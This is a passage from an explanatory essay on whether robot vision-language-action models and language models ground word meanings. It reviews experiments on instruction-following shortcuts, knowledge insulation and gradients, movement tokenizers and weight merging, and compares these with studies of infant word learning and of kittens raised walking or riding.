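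The robot models π0.5 and OpenWAM were tested alongside GPT-6 Astra and Qwen3.8-Flash, which were used without further training. All four completed tasks more often than they completed them as instructed. GPT-6 Astra is among the strongest general-purpose models of 2026, so a better language model evidently isn't enough to make a robot do exactly what it is told.

These comparisons leave out some of the best current VLAs, including Gemini Robotics 2.5 and π0.7. The RoboFollow researchers note that Physical Intelligence reports better instruction-following from π0.7, which was trained on more varied data with richer context. That kind of training might well weaken the shortcuts, but the reported improvement was measured on different tests.

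### What task success proves about language

A robot may improve because of better vision, more data or a better controller, so its success alone doesn't show that its language is grounded. Researchers often present it as evidence of grounding anyway. Guo, Li and colleagues (2026) point out the other explanations in *What Language Does and What the Evidence Supports*, an audit of 105 papers on language in robots and other embodied agents. In one system, changing the part that produced the movements made a large difference to success, even though the vision and language part stayed the same.

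Most papers in the audit addressed this problem, with 85 (81.0%) using a matched comparison to separate the contribution of language from its main rival explanation. Only 30 (28.6%) showed an agent observing the outcome of an action and changing a later attempt because of it. These figures are only a rough guide to practice across the field, because one researcher led the classification and the sample wasn't designed to represent the whole field.

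Even a good matched comparison may not establish grounding. Removing π0's instruction greatly reduced its success on LIBERO, which shows that language contributed something. But for the groceries, the model had learned to associate an item's name with its location during training. Researchers had to move the item as well as change the words to discover this.

Wu, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *The Mechanistic Emergence of Symbol Grounding in Language Models*, looked for links inside much simpler models, which didn't control robots. They trained small networks from scratch on transcripts of people talking with children. Each word had two unrelated tokens, one for descriptions of the scene and one for speech, so the network had to learn that "book" in the description "takes book from mother" was related to "book" in the spoken sentence "I love this book".

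The researchers measured how much the right scene word helped the network predict the spoken word. For example, if the probability of "book" were 20% after a scene with a book and 5% after a scene with a toy, the gain would be the natural logarithm of 20/5, or about 1.4. They averaged the gain over 100 nouns.

A network might get such a gain by memorising which tokens often appear together. Early in training, words whose two tokens appeared together more often tended to show larger gains. This relationship later weakened while the average gain kept growing, so how often the tokens appeared together couldn't fully explain what the network had learned. The LSTM, an older type of network, never developed much of a gain.

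Wu and colleagues also identified a few attention heads (components that move information between tokens) that carried information from the scene word to the point where the network predicted the spoken word. Switching these heads off made the network worse at predicting the spoken words, while switching off the same number of other heads had almost no effect. The pattern was similar but weaker when images replaced the written scenes.

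These results count against the idea that a network can only store which words occur together. But the links came from regularities in the training data, and in the main experiment each link connected one token to another. Wu and colleagues acknowledge that this experiment can be seen as a study of how symbols connect to one another. Switching off an attention head, like the cuts in π0.5, shows that the network uses the link, but it can't show that the link connects a word to an actual book.

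### Finding the butter and knowing what counts as butter

In most of these robot experiments, "grounding" means finding a named object in view and reaching for it. Harnad requires more, including the ability to tell butter from everything it might be confused with and the ability to use the word to describe new things. π0.5 can find a moved block of butter among a few familiar groceries without either ability.

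A few of the tests come closer to Harnad's question about categories. When BeTTER replaced a red apple with a red block, π0.5 avoided treating the block as an apple in 85% of trials. But on a cluttered desk with a new layout, all three models often grasped the wrong objects, such as a computer mouse when the task was to clear away rubbish.

Other tests, unlike PVAE-BERT's, use objects that were missing from the fine-tuning data. Fang and colleagues put items such as bananas, apples and drink cans into LIBERO scenes and asked for them by name. When Zhang and colleagues ran these tests, π0.5 reached for the banana in 58%, 2% and 52% of attempts, depending on the scene. Their correction raised these rates to 98%, 44% and 74%. The model reached for an apple in no more than 8% of attempts, with or without the correction.

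π0.5 may have handled bananas in its earlier robot training, so we can't be sure that the word's link to the fruit came from images and text alone. But the arm was reaching for something that had no usual place in these scenes, and memory of a place can't easily explain that.

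## Whether action training changes what the model's words represent

Training a robot to reach for a banana may change its language model's representation of "banana", or it may only teach the arm to use the existing representation. In the second case, the word now helps control the arm, but perhaps nothing else about it has changed. What the robot learned from handling bananas would stay outside the part of the network that relates "banana" to other words.

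### What text leaves out

Action training can add something to what a model's words represent only if something is missing already. Xu, Peng and colleagues (2025) looked for such gaps in *Large language models without grounding recover non-sensorimotor but not sensorimotor features*. They had four language models rate thousands of words on scales that people had already used.

The human ratings came from two earlier surveys, of 829 and 3,500 people. Seven scales measured general features, such as how pleasant something is or how easy it is to imagine. Six covered the senses; for example, people rated how much they experience "flower" by smelling. Five covered actions with parts of the body, such as the hand and arm or the foot and leg. The sensory and motor comparisons used 4,442 words.

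People don't agree perfectly with one another, so the researchers used human disagreement as the yardstick. They checked whether a model's ratings resembled a person's about as closely as another person's did. With four models, each scale gives four comparisons:

| Scales | Comparisons in which the model did as well as another person |
|---|---|
| General features | 16 of 28 |
| Senses | 4 of 24 |
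| Body parts | 2 of 20 |

GPT-4, which was trained on images as well as text, had all six successes on the senses and body parts. GPT-3.5 and PaLM, which were trained on text alone, had none, but Gemini also had none, although it too was trained on images.

*Does Conceptual Representation Require Embodiment?* (Xu, Peng and colleagues, 2023), an earlier version of the study, gives correlations between the models' ratings and people's. A correlation of 1 means that the model ranked the words in the same order as people did, and 0 means no relation. GPT-3.5 scored over 0.90 for pleasantness, but only 0.38 for the foot and leg and 0.27 for vision. GPT-4 scored 0.58 for the foot and leg and 0.76 for vision.

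GPT-4 improved most over GPT-3.5 on the scales most closely linked to vision in people's own ratings, and the strength of that link explained about 70% of the variation in the gains. For Gemini and PaLM, it explained 26%. Training on images probably helped, but the companies don't publish enough about these models to rule out other causes. Xu and colleagues also found that DeepSeek-V3, a text model, did about as well as GPT-4. Images therefore can't be the only way to narrow the gap.

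The researchers suggest that the models may rate movement poorly because people seldom write about which muscles they use, or because a grasp of movement depends on having moved. If the first explanation is right, more text could supply the missing information. *Contextualized sensorimotor norms* describes a study in which Wu, Conde and colleagues fine-tuned models on some of the human ratings, which substantially improved the models' ratings. Evidently a model can learn how strongly people connect "kick" with feet without having a body.

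When the researchers asked models how much they experienced a word through the body, the models kept answering that they had no body, so the researchers asked how much "human beings" experience it instead. The answers therefore measure what a model can report about people. A good score would show that the model has this information, but not that its own word "kick" has any link to kicking. The four models also date from 2023, and current ones may well do better.

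### How an error in a movement reaches the language model

Training adjusts a network using a *gradient*, which gives, for each connection, the rate at which the loss would rise or fall if that connection became slightly stronger. Training then changes each connection a little in the direction that lowers the loss. The computer finds the gradient by working backwards from the output, so an error in a robot's movement can change any part of the network that contributed to it.

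In π0, such errors reach the language model through the action expert. Driess, Springenberg and colleagues (2025) argue in *Knowledge Insulating Vision-Language-Action Models* that this can damage the language model because the action expert starts with random connection strengths.

A toy network with two connections shows why. The language model multiplies an input of 1 by a connection $u$ to get its internal state. The action expert multiplies that state by a connection $w$ to get a movement, $y$. The correct movement is 3, so the loss and its gradient for $u$ are:

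$$L = (y - 3)^2, \qquad \frac{\partial L}{\partial u} = 2\,(y - 3)\,w$$

Let $u$ be 2.

- If $w$ happens to start at 0.5, the movement is 1 and the gradient for $u$ is −2. Training makes $u$ stronger.
- If $w$ happens to start at −0.5, the movement is −1 and the gradient for $u$ is 4. Training makes $u$ weaker.

The instruction, the scene and the correct movement are the same in both cases, but the language model changes in opposite directions because of a chance difference in the action expert. The action expert's gradients should become more useful as it improves, but by then the language model may have lost some of what it learned from text and images.

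### Blocking the gradient

*Knowledge insulation*, the method that Driess and colleagues propose, lets the action expert read the language model without changing it. It works as follows:

1. The action expert reads the language model's internal states as before, so it can use whatever they contain about the instruction and the scene.
2. When the computer works backwards from an error in the movement, it treats those states as fixed numbers. In the toy network, it would change $w$ and leave $u$ alone.
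3. The engineers also compress each recorded movement into a short string of tokens, and the language model learns to predict these tokens just as it learned to predict words. This gives it a gradient of its own.
4. The action expert can't read the movement tokens, which would give away the answer.
5. The training data also include captions, questions about images and other material without movements.

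When the robot is operating, only the action expert produces movements. The tokens serve only to teach the language model during training. The name "insulation" is slightly misleading, because the language model does learn from the robot's movements, but through the tokens rather than the action expert.

The researchers compared knowledge insulation with two simpler methods on real robots, giving each model ten attempts at each task. In the first, they froze the pretrained model and trained only the new parts. This scored 0% at folding shirts and did badly at putting items into a kitchen drawer. In the second, they let the action expert's gradients through to the pretrained model. These models had trouble following instructions in the drawer task, and when π0 was told to put a spoon in a bin, it picked up a piece of rubbish. Knowledge insulation did best in the drawer task, which was set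 somewhere absent from the training data. At clearing a table, π0 needed 7.5 times as many training steps to reach a level similar to knowledge insulation's.

The frozen model's failure suggests that pretraining on text and images leaves out something a robot needs, and that a new network can't supply it from the old one's representations. The failure is weaker evidence that the representations of words had to change, because the frozen part also processes the camera images. It may have represented "spoon" perfectly well but lacked precise information about the gripper's position. Driess and colleagues measured the robots' behavior and didn't examine how the word embeddings changed.

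The problem with unrestricted gradients is more relevant to language, because robots trained that way could handle objects but were worse at picking the one they were told to pick. But this damage isn't inevitable. When the researchers let the gradients through and mixed in general data about images, the robot also followed instructions well when clearing a table.

Protecting the language model doesn't prevent shortcuts either. π0-FAST, which has no action expert because its language model outputs the movement tokens itself, followed instructions well in these experiments. But in the grocery tests, it almost always reached for where the requested item used to be. Driess and colleagues say their own method is still "far from perfect" at following language, probably because correlations in the training data sometimes lead the model to ignore instructions.

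### Writing movements in words

A VLA can also lose its ability to answer questions. *What Transfers in Robot Learning?* (He and Xu, 2026), a survey of 232 works, points out that action training can erode the abilities that led designers to choose a vision-language model, one pretrained on images and text.

In *Actions as Language*, Hancock, Wu and colleagues (2025) tested OpenVLA on twelve sets of questions about images and text. It scored zero on ten of them, including one about writing in photographs, on which the model it was built from had scored 42.5%. Some of these zeros probably come from a failure to produce a usable answer rather than a loss of all the relevant knowledge, because OpenVLA scored zero on the English version of one test but 43% on the Chinese version.

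Hancock and colleagues think the loss occurs because strings of movement tokens look nothing like the text a model learned from. Their system, VLM2VLA, expresses movements in ordinary language. It first writes a subtask, then a rough plan such as "move primarily downward and slightly right", then distances as numbers. They also fine-tuned it with LoRA, which leaves the model's original connections unchanged and trains a small set of additions. VLM2VLA kept more than 85% of the original model's performance on the questions.

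The researchers trained a second version the same way, but replaced the digits in the movements with the ten tokens the original model was least likely to use. This version did about as well on the questions. Both versions then had to pick up the item above a picture of Ash Ketchum, a *Pokémon* character who doesn't appear in the robot's training data. The version trained with digits succeeded in 60% of its 30 attempts, and the other in 30%.

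Both versions retained most of what they had learned about images and words, but one used it better than the other to guide the arm. Preserving a word's representation is therefore not enough to connect it to movement. The form in which a model learns movements also matters, perhaps because the model has already learned how "4.2" relates to other numbers but has learned no such relations for a rarely used token.

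Writing everything out makes the robot very slow. VLM2VLA typically took about 6 seconds to generate each set of movements. It also could shift the robot's hand but not rotate it.

### Undoing part of the training

Aissi, Sigaud and colleagues (2026), in *Bring Back Language to Actions*, tried to recover lost abilities after training. They worked with π0-FAST and π0.5, both of which grew out of PaliGemma, a vision-language model. For each layer of the network, they subtracted PaliGemma's connection strengths from the robot model's, which left the changes that robot training had made. They then split these changes into components, from the largest to the smallest, and recombined them:

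$$W_{\text{merged}} = W_{\text{PaliGemma}} + \sum_k \alpha_k C_k$$

Here $C_k$ is one component of the change, and $\alpha_k$ is a number between 0, which undoes that component, and 1, which keeps it. A short training run set these values so that the merged model would write captions like PaliGemma's and produce movements like the robot model's.

The table shows accuracy on two kinds of question and the average success rate on three parts of LIBERO, the set of simulated arm tasks.

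| Model | Questions about photographs | Spatial questions in a robot's surroundings | Robot tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| PaliGemma | 53.8% | 21.7% | 0% |
| π0-FAST | 9.9% | 5.7% | 80.0% |
| π0-FAST, merged | 28.9% | 14.1% | 71.4% |
| π0.5 | 8.2% | 0% | 91.3% |
| π0.5, merged | 48.7% | 17.3% | 90.2% |

The merged π0.5 recovered most of PaliGemma's ability to answer questions and controlled the robot arm almost as well as it had before the merge. Simply averaging the weights of PaliGemma and π0-FAST produced a model that answered 21.7% of the questions about photographs and failed every robot task.

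Aissi and colleagues also tried keeping only the largest components of the change that robot training made to each layer. With 16 components, the model's captions were about as good as they would get, but the arm never succeeded. It succeeded in 64% of attempts with 256 components and in over 90% with 1,024. They conclude that language depends on a few directions of change and movement on many. The language result isn't very surprising, because a model that keeps only 16 components is otherwise just PaliGemma. The movement result is more informative. Robot training evidently changed the network in many small ways, so π0.5 isn't an unchanged language model connected to an arm.

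These results still don't settle whether the robot models had lost their knowledge or only the ability to express it. Merging partly restores PaliGemma's original connections, so the recovered knowledge may have come from them. The results also don't show that the robot benefits. The researchers tested the merged models on ordinary LIBERO tasks, in which a robot can often succeed without attending closely to its instructions. They didn't move the butter to test whether a model that could describe the scene again had also become better at finding things in it.

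Some designers avoid the loss by freezing the vision-language model and training only an attached module. SmolVLA is built this way and can control an arm, so freezing doesn't always fail as badly as it did with the shirts. In the grocery tests, however, SmolVLA mostly ignored new requests.

### What movement adds to a verb

Verbs are a good place to look for a contribution from movement, because some describe how a person does something as well as the result. In *Lost in Reconstruction*, Li, Jangir and colleagues (2026) measured the two contributions in 27,271 recordings of people steering a real robot arm, each with an instruction containing one of 17 verbs.

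They trained one classifier to guess the verb from the arm's movements, another to guess it from pictures of the scene before and after, and a third to guess it from both. The better a classifier's guesses, the more information its input contains about the verb:

$$I(Y;X) = H(Y) - H(Y \mid X)$$

$H(Y)$ is the uncertainty about the verb before the classifier is given the input $X$, and $H(Y \mid X)$ is the uncertainty that remains afterward. Both are measured in bits. One bit is the information in the answer to a yes-or-no question whose two answers are equally likely.

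Adding the movements to the pictures gave 0.059 bits, while adding the pictures to the movements gave 0.282 bits. "Move" and "put" together accounted for about two-thirds of what the movements added. The movements added nothing measurable for "fold", since the pictures already show an unfolded cloth and then a folded one.

The movements add a little information about the verb that the two pictures lack. On their own, the movements contained 1.26 bits about the verb, roughly 95% of which was also available from the pictures. The remaining 5% need not depend on having a body. The pictures show only the start and end of the action, and a camera that filmed all of it would also have recorded the arm's path and the moment when the gripper closed.

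Turning movements into tokens loses much of the information about which verb describes them. Tokenizers are typically trained to reproduce joint or hand positions as accurately as possible, but people may use different verbs for two movements whose positions are numerically close. Li and colleagues tested three common types of tokenizer and found that all three kept less information about the verb than the original movements had, and generally lost more as compression increased.

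This may limit knowledge insulation, which relies on FAST tokens, one of the three types, to teach the language model about movement. The action expert works with the uncompressed movements, but its gradient never reaches the language model. Blocking that gradient may therefore keep out some information about verbs as well as preventing damage to the language model, though nobody has tested this.

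Li and colleagues designed a tokenizer, SALT, to keep more of the information. SALT is trained both to reproduce movements and to encode them so that a frozen vision-language model can recover the instruction from the codes. A robot model trained with SALT's tokens succeeded in 71.9% of simulated tasks, compared with 42.7% for a similar tokenizer without the language requirement and 31.2% for FAST. Some of SALT's codes came to represent mainly one kind of action, such as flipping something over.

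These are large gains, but the influence runs from words to movements. The vision-language model stays fixed while SALT learns codes for movements that fit it. PVAE-BERT's embeddings of movements likewise came to follow the order of its descriptions. SALT shows that a robot learns better when its movements are sorted the way language sorts them. The success rates don't show whether the later robot training changed what "flip" represents in the language model.

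### Instructions learned only through action

In *Alignment among Language, Vision and Action Representations*, Milano and Nolfi (2026) took a network that had never been trained on ordinary text and trained it to carry out instructions. They then compared its embeddings of those instructions with the embeddings produced by well-known language models.

The network controlled an agent in BabyAI, a simple simulated grid world containing coloured balls, boxes and keys. It learned to copy a program that could carry out every instruction. Each of the 108 instructions combined one of six verb phrases, such as "go to" or "avoid", with one of three objects and one of six colours. The trained agent succeeded in 85% to 95% of attempts, depending on the task.

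To compare two models, the researchers listed the 15 instructions whose embeddings were most similar to each instruction's in each model, then measured the fraction that appeared on both lists. The action network's overlap with LLaMA, Qwen and DeepSeek, which all learned from text, was 0.70 to 0.73. (The researchers' table of averages gives slightly lower figures, 0.68 to 0.70.) Its overlap was 0.35 with BERT and 0.31 with CLIP, while random embeddings gave 0.13.

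Milano and Nolfi conclude that language and action lead to partly shared structures of meaning. But the instructions also share a lot of wording, and we can work out how similar the structures in two systems would be from that overlap alone, if the systems represented none of the words' meanings.

"Go to the red ball" has the same verb phrase as 17 other instructions. If two systems both rank these 17 as its nearest neighbours, but each in random order, the expected overlap between their first $k$ neighbours is $k/17$. Suppose instead that both systems count shared words. Twelve instructions differ from "go to the red ball" in only one part: five in the verb phrase, two in the object and five in the colour. These 12 would come first, again in random order. The table compares both imaginary pairs with the real pair.

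| Neighbours compared | Random embeddings | Action network and LLaMA | Same verb phrase | Most shared words |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.01 | 0.04 | 0.06 | 0.08 |
| 5 | 0.04 | 0.25 | 0.29 | 0.42 |
| 10 | 0.08 | 0.47 | 0.59 | 0.83 |
| 15 | 0.13 | 0.70 | 0.88 | 0.81 |

Both imaginary pairs overlap more than the action network and LLaMA do, so shared wording could explain the whole match. The real scores also rise in an almost straight line, as we would expect if the two models agreed on a broad group of about 21 neighbours for each instruction but hardly at all on which were closest.

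This doesn't prove that shared wording is the explanation, but Milano and Nolfi's controls can't rule it out. They compared their results with random embeddings and with a shuffled list of instructions, and both remove the effect of shared wording along with any effect of meaning. The untrained action network would be a better control, since two instructions that share most of their words would give it mostly the same input. Testing synonyms would be better still. "Go to the red ball" and "move towards the red ball" require the same behaviour, while "avoid the red ball" requires the opposite. If the action network and the text models both grouped the first two together and kept the third apart, shared wording couldn't explain the grouping.

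The low score for BERT may also come from the method. For the three large text models, the researchers averaged the embeddings of all the words in an instruction, which gives similar embeddings to instructions that share words. For BERT, they used only the embedding of a marker at the start of the sentence. The comparison is therefore weak evidence that BERT represents actions less well than the other models.

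Suppose a better test confirmed the match. Someone who thinks text is enough could say that the action network had learned by acting what the language models had already learned from text, so connecting them to a robot would add little to their words. Someone who favours grounding could say that the action network had learned real meanings by acting, and that text models had come close to them because people write about a world they act in. The match doesn't favour either reading, because it measures how similar the two sets of embeddings are, not what one could learn from the other.

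It also compares only the relations among instructions. Two networks could arrange all 108 instructions the same way even if only one of them could find a red ball. Milano and Nolfi themselves say that a shared organisation doesn't amount to identical grounding or understanding.

A direct test would compare a language model before and after robot training. Researchers could check whether its representation of "kick" or "squeeze" had moved closer to the human ratings of movement, and whether the change carried over to verbs missing from the robot's instructions. They would also need to train a copy of the model on written descriptions of the same movements. If the copy changed in the same way, the new information would have come from movement, but the model wouldn't have needed to control a robot to get it.

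## Where the comparison with human infants fails

Özdemir and colleagues present PVAE-BERT as a system that learns somewhat as infants do. Infants learn language while they handle things and their caregivers describe the objects and actions involved. The researchers write that artificial agents, too, "can learn language while interacting with their environment". If the comparison held, it would be a strong argument that the robot's words have meaning, because hardly anyone doubts that children's words do.

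Unlike a child, the robot's language model learned from text before it had any link to things, and it needed far more words than a child hears. A separate program steered the arm, and nobody talked with the robot. Some of these differences may only mean that the robot needs more examples than a child to reach the same result. A difference matters for grounding only if it leaves the robot without a connection between words and things that more examples of the same kind wouldn't supply.

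### Six months of looking and listening

An infant sees, hears and touches things for months before understanding any words. PVAE-BERT's language encoder finished pretraining before it received any description of a moving cube, which reverses the order Harnad thinks necessary.

Psychologists used to think that infants began to link words to things even later, between 9 and 15 months, once they could recognise what other people were trying to do. They thought infants spent most of their first year learning the sounds of their language. *At 6–9 months, human infants know the meanings of many common nouns* (Bergelson and Swingley, 2012) challenged this view with an experiment on 33 infants. Each infant sat on a parent's lap in front of a screen that showed, for example, an apple and a mouth. The parent heard a sentence such as "Look at the apple" through headphones and repeated it aloud, while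 an eye tracker recorded where the infant looked.

Of the 33 infants, 26 looked at a picture more when their parent named it than when their parent named the other picture. The average difference was about 7 percentage points, as if an infant looked at the apple 54% of the time after hearing "apple" and 47% after hearing "mouth". The researchers hadn't taught the infants any words or chosen pictures of things from their homes, so the infants must have learned the words in daily life and applied them to new examples. Their parents mostly hadn't noticed. On a checklist of 395 words, the most common answer was that the child understood none.

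Later results are mixed. Bergelson and Swingley (2015), in *Early word comprehension in infants*, obtained the same result with pairs of video clips. But Steil, Friedrich and Schild (2021), in *No Evidence of Robust Noun-Referent Associations*, tested 42 infants who were learning German and found no overall preference for the named picture. The infants did better when one word in a pair was more common than the other, and *Word knowledge in six- to nine-month-old Norwegian infants?* reports success only with such pairs. An infant might pass these trials by matching a familiar-sounding word to a familiar-looking thing, without knowing what the word means. The German study used an unfamiliar man's voice, which may have made the task harder. Early comprehension is probably real, but it seems fragile until about 14 months, when infants in both of Bergelson and Swingley's studies improved sharply.

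The older view, that infants learn sounds before meanings, made them seem a little more like language models, which learn the patterns of a language before anyone connects it to the world. If infants learn sounds and meanings together, they are less like language models.

Infants also start to learn from words alone by 15 months. Luchkina and Waxman (2025), in *Semantic priming supports infants' ability to learn names of unseen objects*, showed infants pictures of familiar things of one kind, such as fruits, and named them. They then used a made-up word, "modi", for an object the infants couldn't see. Later the infants heard "modi" again and saw two unfamiliar objects, only one of which was a fruit. The 15-month-olds favoured the fruit, but the 12-month-olds didn't. A child of 15 months can say only a handful of words, so children can learn this way before they have grounded enough words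 to define all the others.

So infants start with perception, but after that the two routes overlap. These studies can't show whether starting with text would prevent grounding, because no infant starts that way.

### Three hundred years of listening

Frank, Tan and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling cross-situational word learning on children's naturalistic experiences*, analysed recordings from cameras that young children wore on their heads. The microphones picked up an average of 697 utterances an hour. The researchers assume that a child is awake for about 4,000 hours a year, which gives 2.8 million utterances. If an average utterance has four words, a child hears about 11 million words a year. This estimate is probably high, since the recordings include the child's own speech.

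At that rate, a child would need about 300 years to hear the 3.3 billion words in BERT's training text. BERT is small by current standards. Alibaba trained its Qwen3 language models, released in 2025, on about 36 trillion tokens. If a token is about three-quarters of a word, a child would need more than two million years to hear that much.

The 10,000 hours of robot data used to train π0 amount to two and a half years of a child's waking life. A large vision-language-action model (VLA) has thus trained on about as many hours of recorded movement as a toddler has been awake, but on far more language than any person has ever heard.

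The amount of language a learner receives seems to affect mainly how efficiently it learns. *Visual Grounding Helps Learn Word Meanings in Low-Data Regimes* (2023) compared models trained on text alone with models that also received images. Images helped the models learn some aspects of word meaning more efficiently when text was scarce, but the text-only models did as well or better when there was plenty of text. Learning a word more efficiently doesn't give it more meaning, since a child who learns "cup" from ten cups means the same thing by it as a child who needed a thousand.

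Still, these experiments found that the models with images learned different representations from the text-only models, so equal scores don't show that two models have learned the same thing. A child who knows little language has to rely on the scene to work out what a word means. A model trained on trillions of words can do well on many tests without any scene, so its success is weaker evidence than a child's that its words are linked to the world.

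### Kittens that walked and kittens that rode

PVAE-BERT learned from the movements of a robot arm that another program controlled. In 1963, the psychologists Richard Held and Alan Hein published an experiment that seems to show why this might matter. They raised kittens in the dark and, for three hours a day, put them in pairs in a round chamber with striped walls. One kitten walked around in a harness, and its movements pulled the other along in a small basket, so both saw much the same stripes go by.

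Later, the kittens that had walked put out their paws when someone lowered them towards a table, blinked at approaching objects and avoided an apparent drop under a sheet of glass. The kittens that had ridden did none of this, although they recovered after about two days of moving freely in the light. Held and Hein concluded that seeing a changing scene isn't enough for an animal to learn to guide its movements by sight.

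A robot's recordings pair joint positions with camera images, so a network trained on them can learn how the view changes as the arm moves. In this respect, its training is closer to the experience of the walking kitten than to that of the kitten in the basket, whose legs had no effect on what it saw. But like the kitten in the basket, a robot that learns from recordings cannot choose a movement and find out that it was the wrong one.

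It isn't clear that choosing is what helped the kittens. *Where Is the Action in Perception?* (Froese and Ortiz-Garin, 2020) describes a later version of the experiment in which some kittens rode in a cart whose motor they could control, and others sat still and watched moving toy cars. Neither group walked, yet both responded properly to the apparent drop. The experimenters concluded that an animal has to pay attention to changes in the scene but doesn't have to cause them by walking. The kittens could still move their heads and eyes, though, so they weren't entirely passive.

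A more recent study put mice on large trackballs in front of screens. One mouse's running controlled its own display as well as a second mouse's ball and display. The visual part of the second mouse's brain developed poorly. But the second mouse could still try to run differently, so what it saw had no regular relation to what it was doing. This irregularity, rather than the lack of control, might have caused the problem.

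Froese and Ortiz-Garin tried to separate the two explanations with 35 pairs of adults. Both people in a pair held devices that were attached to the same bar and vibrated according to the distance to nearby objects. One person moved the bar while the other let it carry their hand, and both then judged which of two objects was wider. The researchers found no evidence that moving the bar oneself made a difference. This is only weak support for learning from recordings, because adults have already learned to perceive, and some participants used tricks that didn't involve sensing the objects' shape.

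These experiments don't settle whether animals mainly need a regular relation between movement and sensation or need to choose their own movements. Recordings of a robot arm can supply the first but not the second, however many are added. The experiments also concern sight and movement, not words.

### Crawlers, walkers and pointers

The best-known evidence that moving helps with learning words comes from infants who are learning to walk. For *Infant Language Development Is Related to the Acquisition of Walking*, Walle and Campos (2013) asked the parents of 44 infants to report every two weeks on their child's movement and vocabulary. After adjusting for age, the researchers estimated that infants understood 76 words while still crawling, 87 when they began to walk and 96 two weeks later.

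A second study compared infants of about the same age, 12 and a half months, using a checklist of 89 words.

| | Words understood | Words spoken |
|---|---|---|
| 38 crawling infants | 18.7 | 2.7 |
| 37 walking infants | 34.4 | 7.3 |

The researchers also watched some of these infants play for ten minutes with a parent in the room. Parents spoke to crawlers and walkers about equally, but more speech from parents was associated with a larger vocabulary only among the walkers. Walking may therefore change how infants use the language around them, perhaps because walkers can carry things to a parent or see where the parent is looking.

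Walle and Campos don't claim that walking causes the growth in vocabulary, since nobody can assign infants at random to start walking. The vocabulary figures also come from parents, who might credit a child with more words once the child can walk. Walle (2016), in *Infant Social Development across the Transition from Crawling to Walking*, found that parents came to see their infants more as individuals after a few weeks of walking. But according to a review, *Do Gross and Fine Motor Skills Differentially Contribute to Language Outcomes?*, walking experience still predicted vocabulary in that study after Walle allowed for this change. Walle and colleagues also found the link in both American and Chinese infants, according to UC Merced's *Developmental Professor finds the development of walking/talking are linked across cultures* (2015).

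However, Moore, Dailey and colleagues (2019) found in *Point, Walk, Talk* that walkers didn't have larger vocabularies than crawlers. They followed 44 infants from 6 to 18 months, using home recordings as well as parents' reports, and found that infants who pointed had larger vocabularies than infants who didn't. If walking helps mainly by giving infants new ways to involve other people, a robot wouldn't get the same benefit from having legs.

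### Naming what the child is looking at

Pointing can bring about *joint attention*, in which two people attend to the same thing and each is aware that the other is doing so. When an infant points at a dog and the parent looks and says "dog", the infant hears the name while both are attending to the dog. Moore and colleagues describe earlier findings that infants tend to start talking about objects a few months after pointing at them, and that older infants seem to point at an object to get its name. In one study, infants whom researchers encouraged to point more also gained vocabulary.

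Caregivers can help children learn words by following the child's attention. In 1986, Michael Tomasello and Michael Jeffrey Farrar taught new words to 17-month-olds. The children learned a word better when the adult named a toy they were already attending to than when the adult tried to direct their attention to a different toy.

Children can also follow the adult's attention. In experiments that Dare Baldwin published in the early 1990s, an adult waited until a child was absorbed in one new toy, then looked at another toy inside a bucket and said a new word. Children of about 18 months looked up to see where the adult was looking. When Baldwin tested them later, they took the word to be the name of the toy in the bucket. A learner that linked every word to whatever it was looking at would have attached the word to the wrong toy.

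PVAE-BERT's binding loss links each description to the movement that comes with it. This works because the researchers made sure that every description was about the movement it was paired with. The people who collect recordings for a VLA likewise attach each instruction to a recording of someone carrying it out. In both cases, engineers settle in advance what the words are about, which a child and a caregiver have to do together.

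If this is all that joint attention does, its absence matters only for efficiency, and careful labelling can replace it. Some psychologists think it does more. *Meaning as mentalization* describes an unsettled debate over whether children learn words by association or have to recognise what a speaker intends. On the second view, a child who learns "dog" learns that people use the word to direct one another's attention to dogs, and training on labelled recordings doesn't necessarily teach a robot this.

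The youngest infants are a problem for the second view. Bergelson and Swingley point out that if infants know words at six months, either they can recognise intentions earlier than psychologists thought or they can learn words without doing so. Infants may not need much direct conversation, either. *Infants who are rarely spoken to nevertheless understand many words* reports that such infants looked longer at a picture after hearing its name, and that the effect grew with age. They still live among people who talk to one another, so they could learn by watching and listening. But the result makes it harder to argue that a robot can't have grounded words simply because nobody converses with it.

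### A network that watches through a child's camera

In a 2024 study, Wai Keen Vong and colleagues tested how much can be learned by association. They trained a neural network on 61 hours of video from one child's head-mounted camera and a transcript of what people said to the child. The network learned to match video frames with the words spoken at that moment, much as the binding loss matches movements with descriptions. It had no body and no information about where anyone was looking.

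The researchers then gave the network a word and four images, one of which matched the word. Guessing would be correct 25% of the time. The network chose correctly about 62% of the time when the images came from the child's own videos, and about 35% of the time with new photographs of 64 kinds of object.

In *On the robustness of modeling grounded word learning*, Vong and Lake (2025) repeated the study with about 500 hours of video from three children. They trained separate networks on each child's recordings. Networks for all three children learned links between words and things, but how well they did varied by child. Frank and colleagues used 2,441 hours from 48 children. They also tried a vision encoder already trained on about 1.7 billion images from the internet. The table shows the results with new photographs.

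| Recordings used for training | Vision encoder learned from | Correct choices |
|---|---|---|
| 61 hours, one child | The child's video | About 35% |
| 2,441 hours, 48 children | Internet images | 81.6% |
| Only the moments when someone referred to a visible object | Internet images | 88.8% |

The scores were far lower when Frank and colleagues used vision encoders trained only on the children's videos. These encoders could sort the test photographs into categories almost perfectly, so the difficulty was finding the right object in a cluttered home. The researchers conclude that learning words this way requires good visual representations. This partly supports Harnad, who thinks naming is easy once a learner can tell things apart. But the internet encoder had learned from photographs, without doing anything to the objects in them.

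The last row of the table shows how much it helps when words match the scene. An AI model judged that only 10% of the utterances referred to something visible, but comparison with human judgments suggests the true figure is about 16%. Training on this small part of the data worked better than training on all of it. When the researchers trained on only the rest, scores fell sharply. A child who can tell from a parent's gaze which utterances refer to something nearby would know which ones to learn from.

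These networks never acted, but the children who wore the cameras turned towards things that interested them, picked them up and brought them closer. Adults often talked about what the children were doing. Each network is a little like a kitten carried in a basket by another animal, because the children's actions selected useful views for it. The study shows that a learner can link names to things without acting, but not that the links would be as easy to learn if nobody had acted.

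The networks also improve at a different pace from children. They begin to learn from very little data and then improve gradually. A one-year-old recognises few of the test words despite having had more hours of experience than any of these networks, but learns very quickly over the next year. Frank and colleagues suggest that better memory, attention and understanding of other people might explain the acceleration. They studied only names for objects, but instructions for robots also depend on verbs, which are harder to learn by matching words with scenes.

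### Children who can barely move

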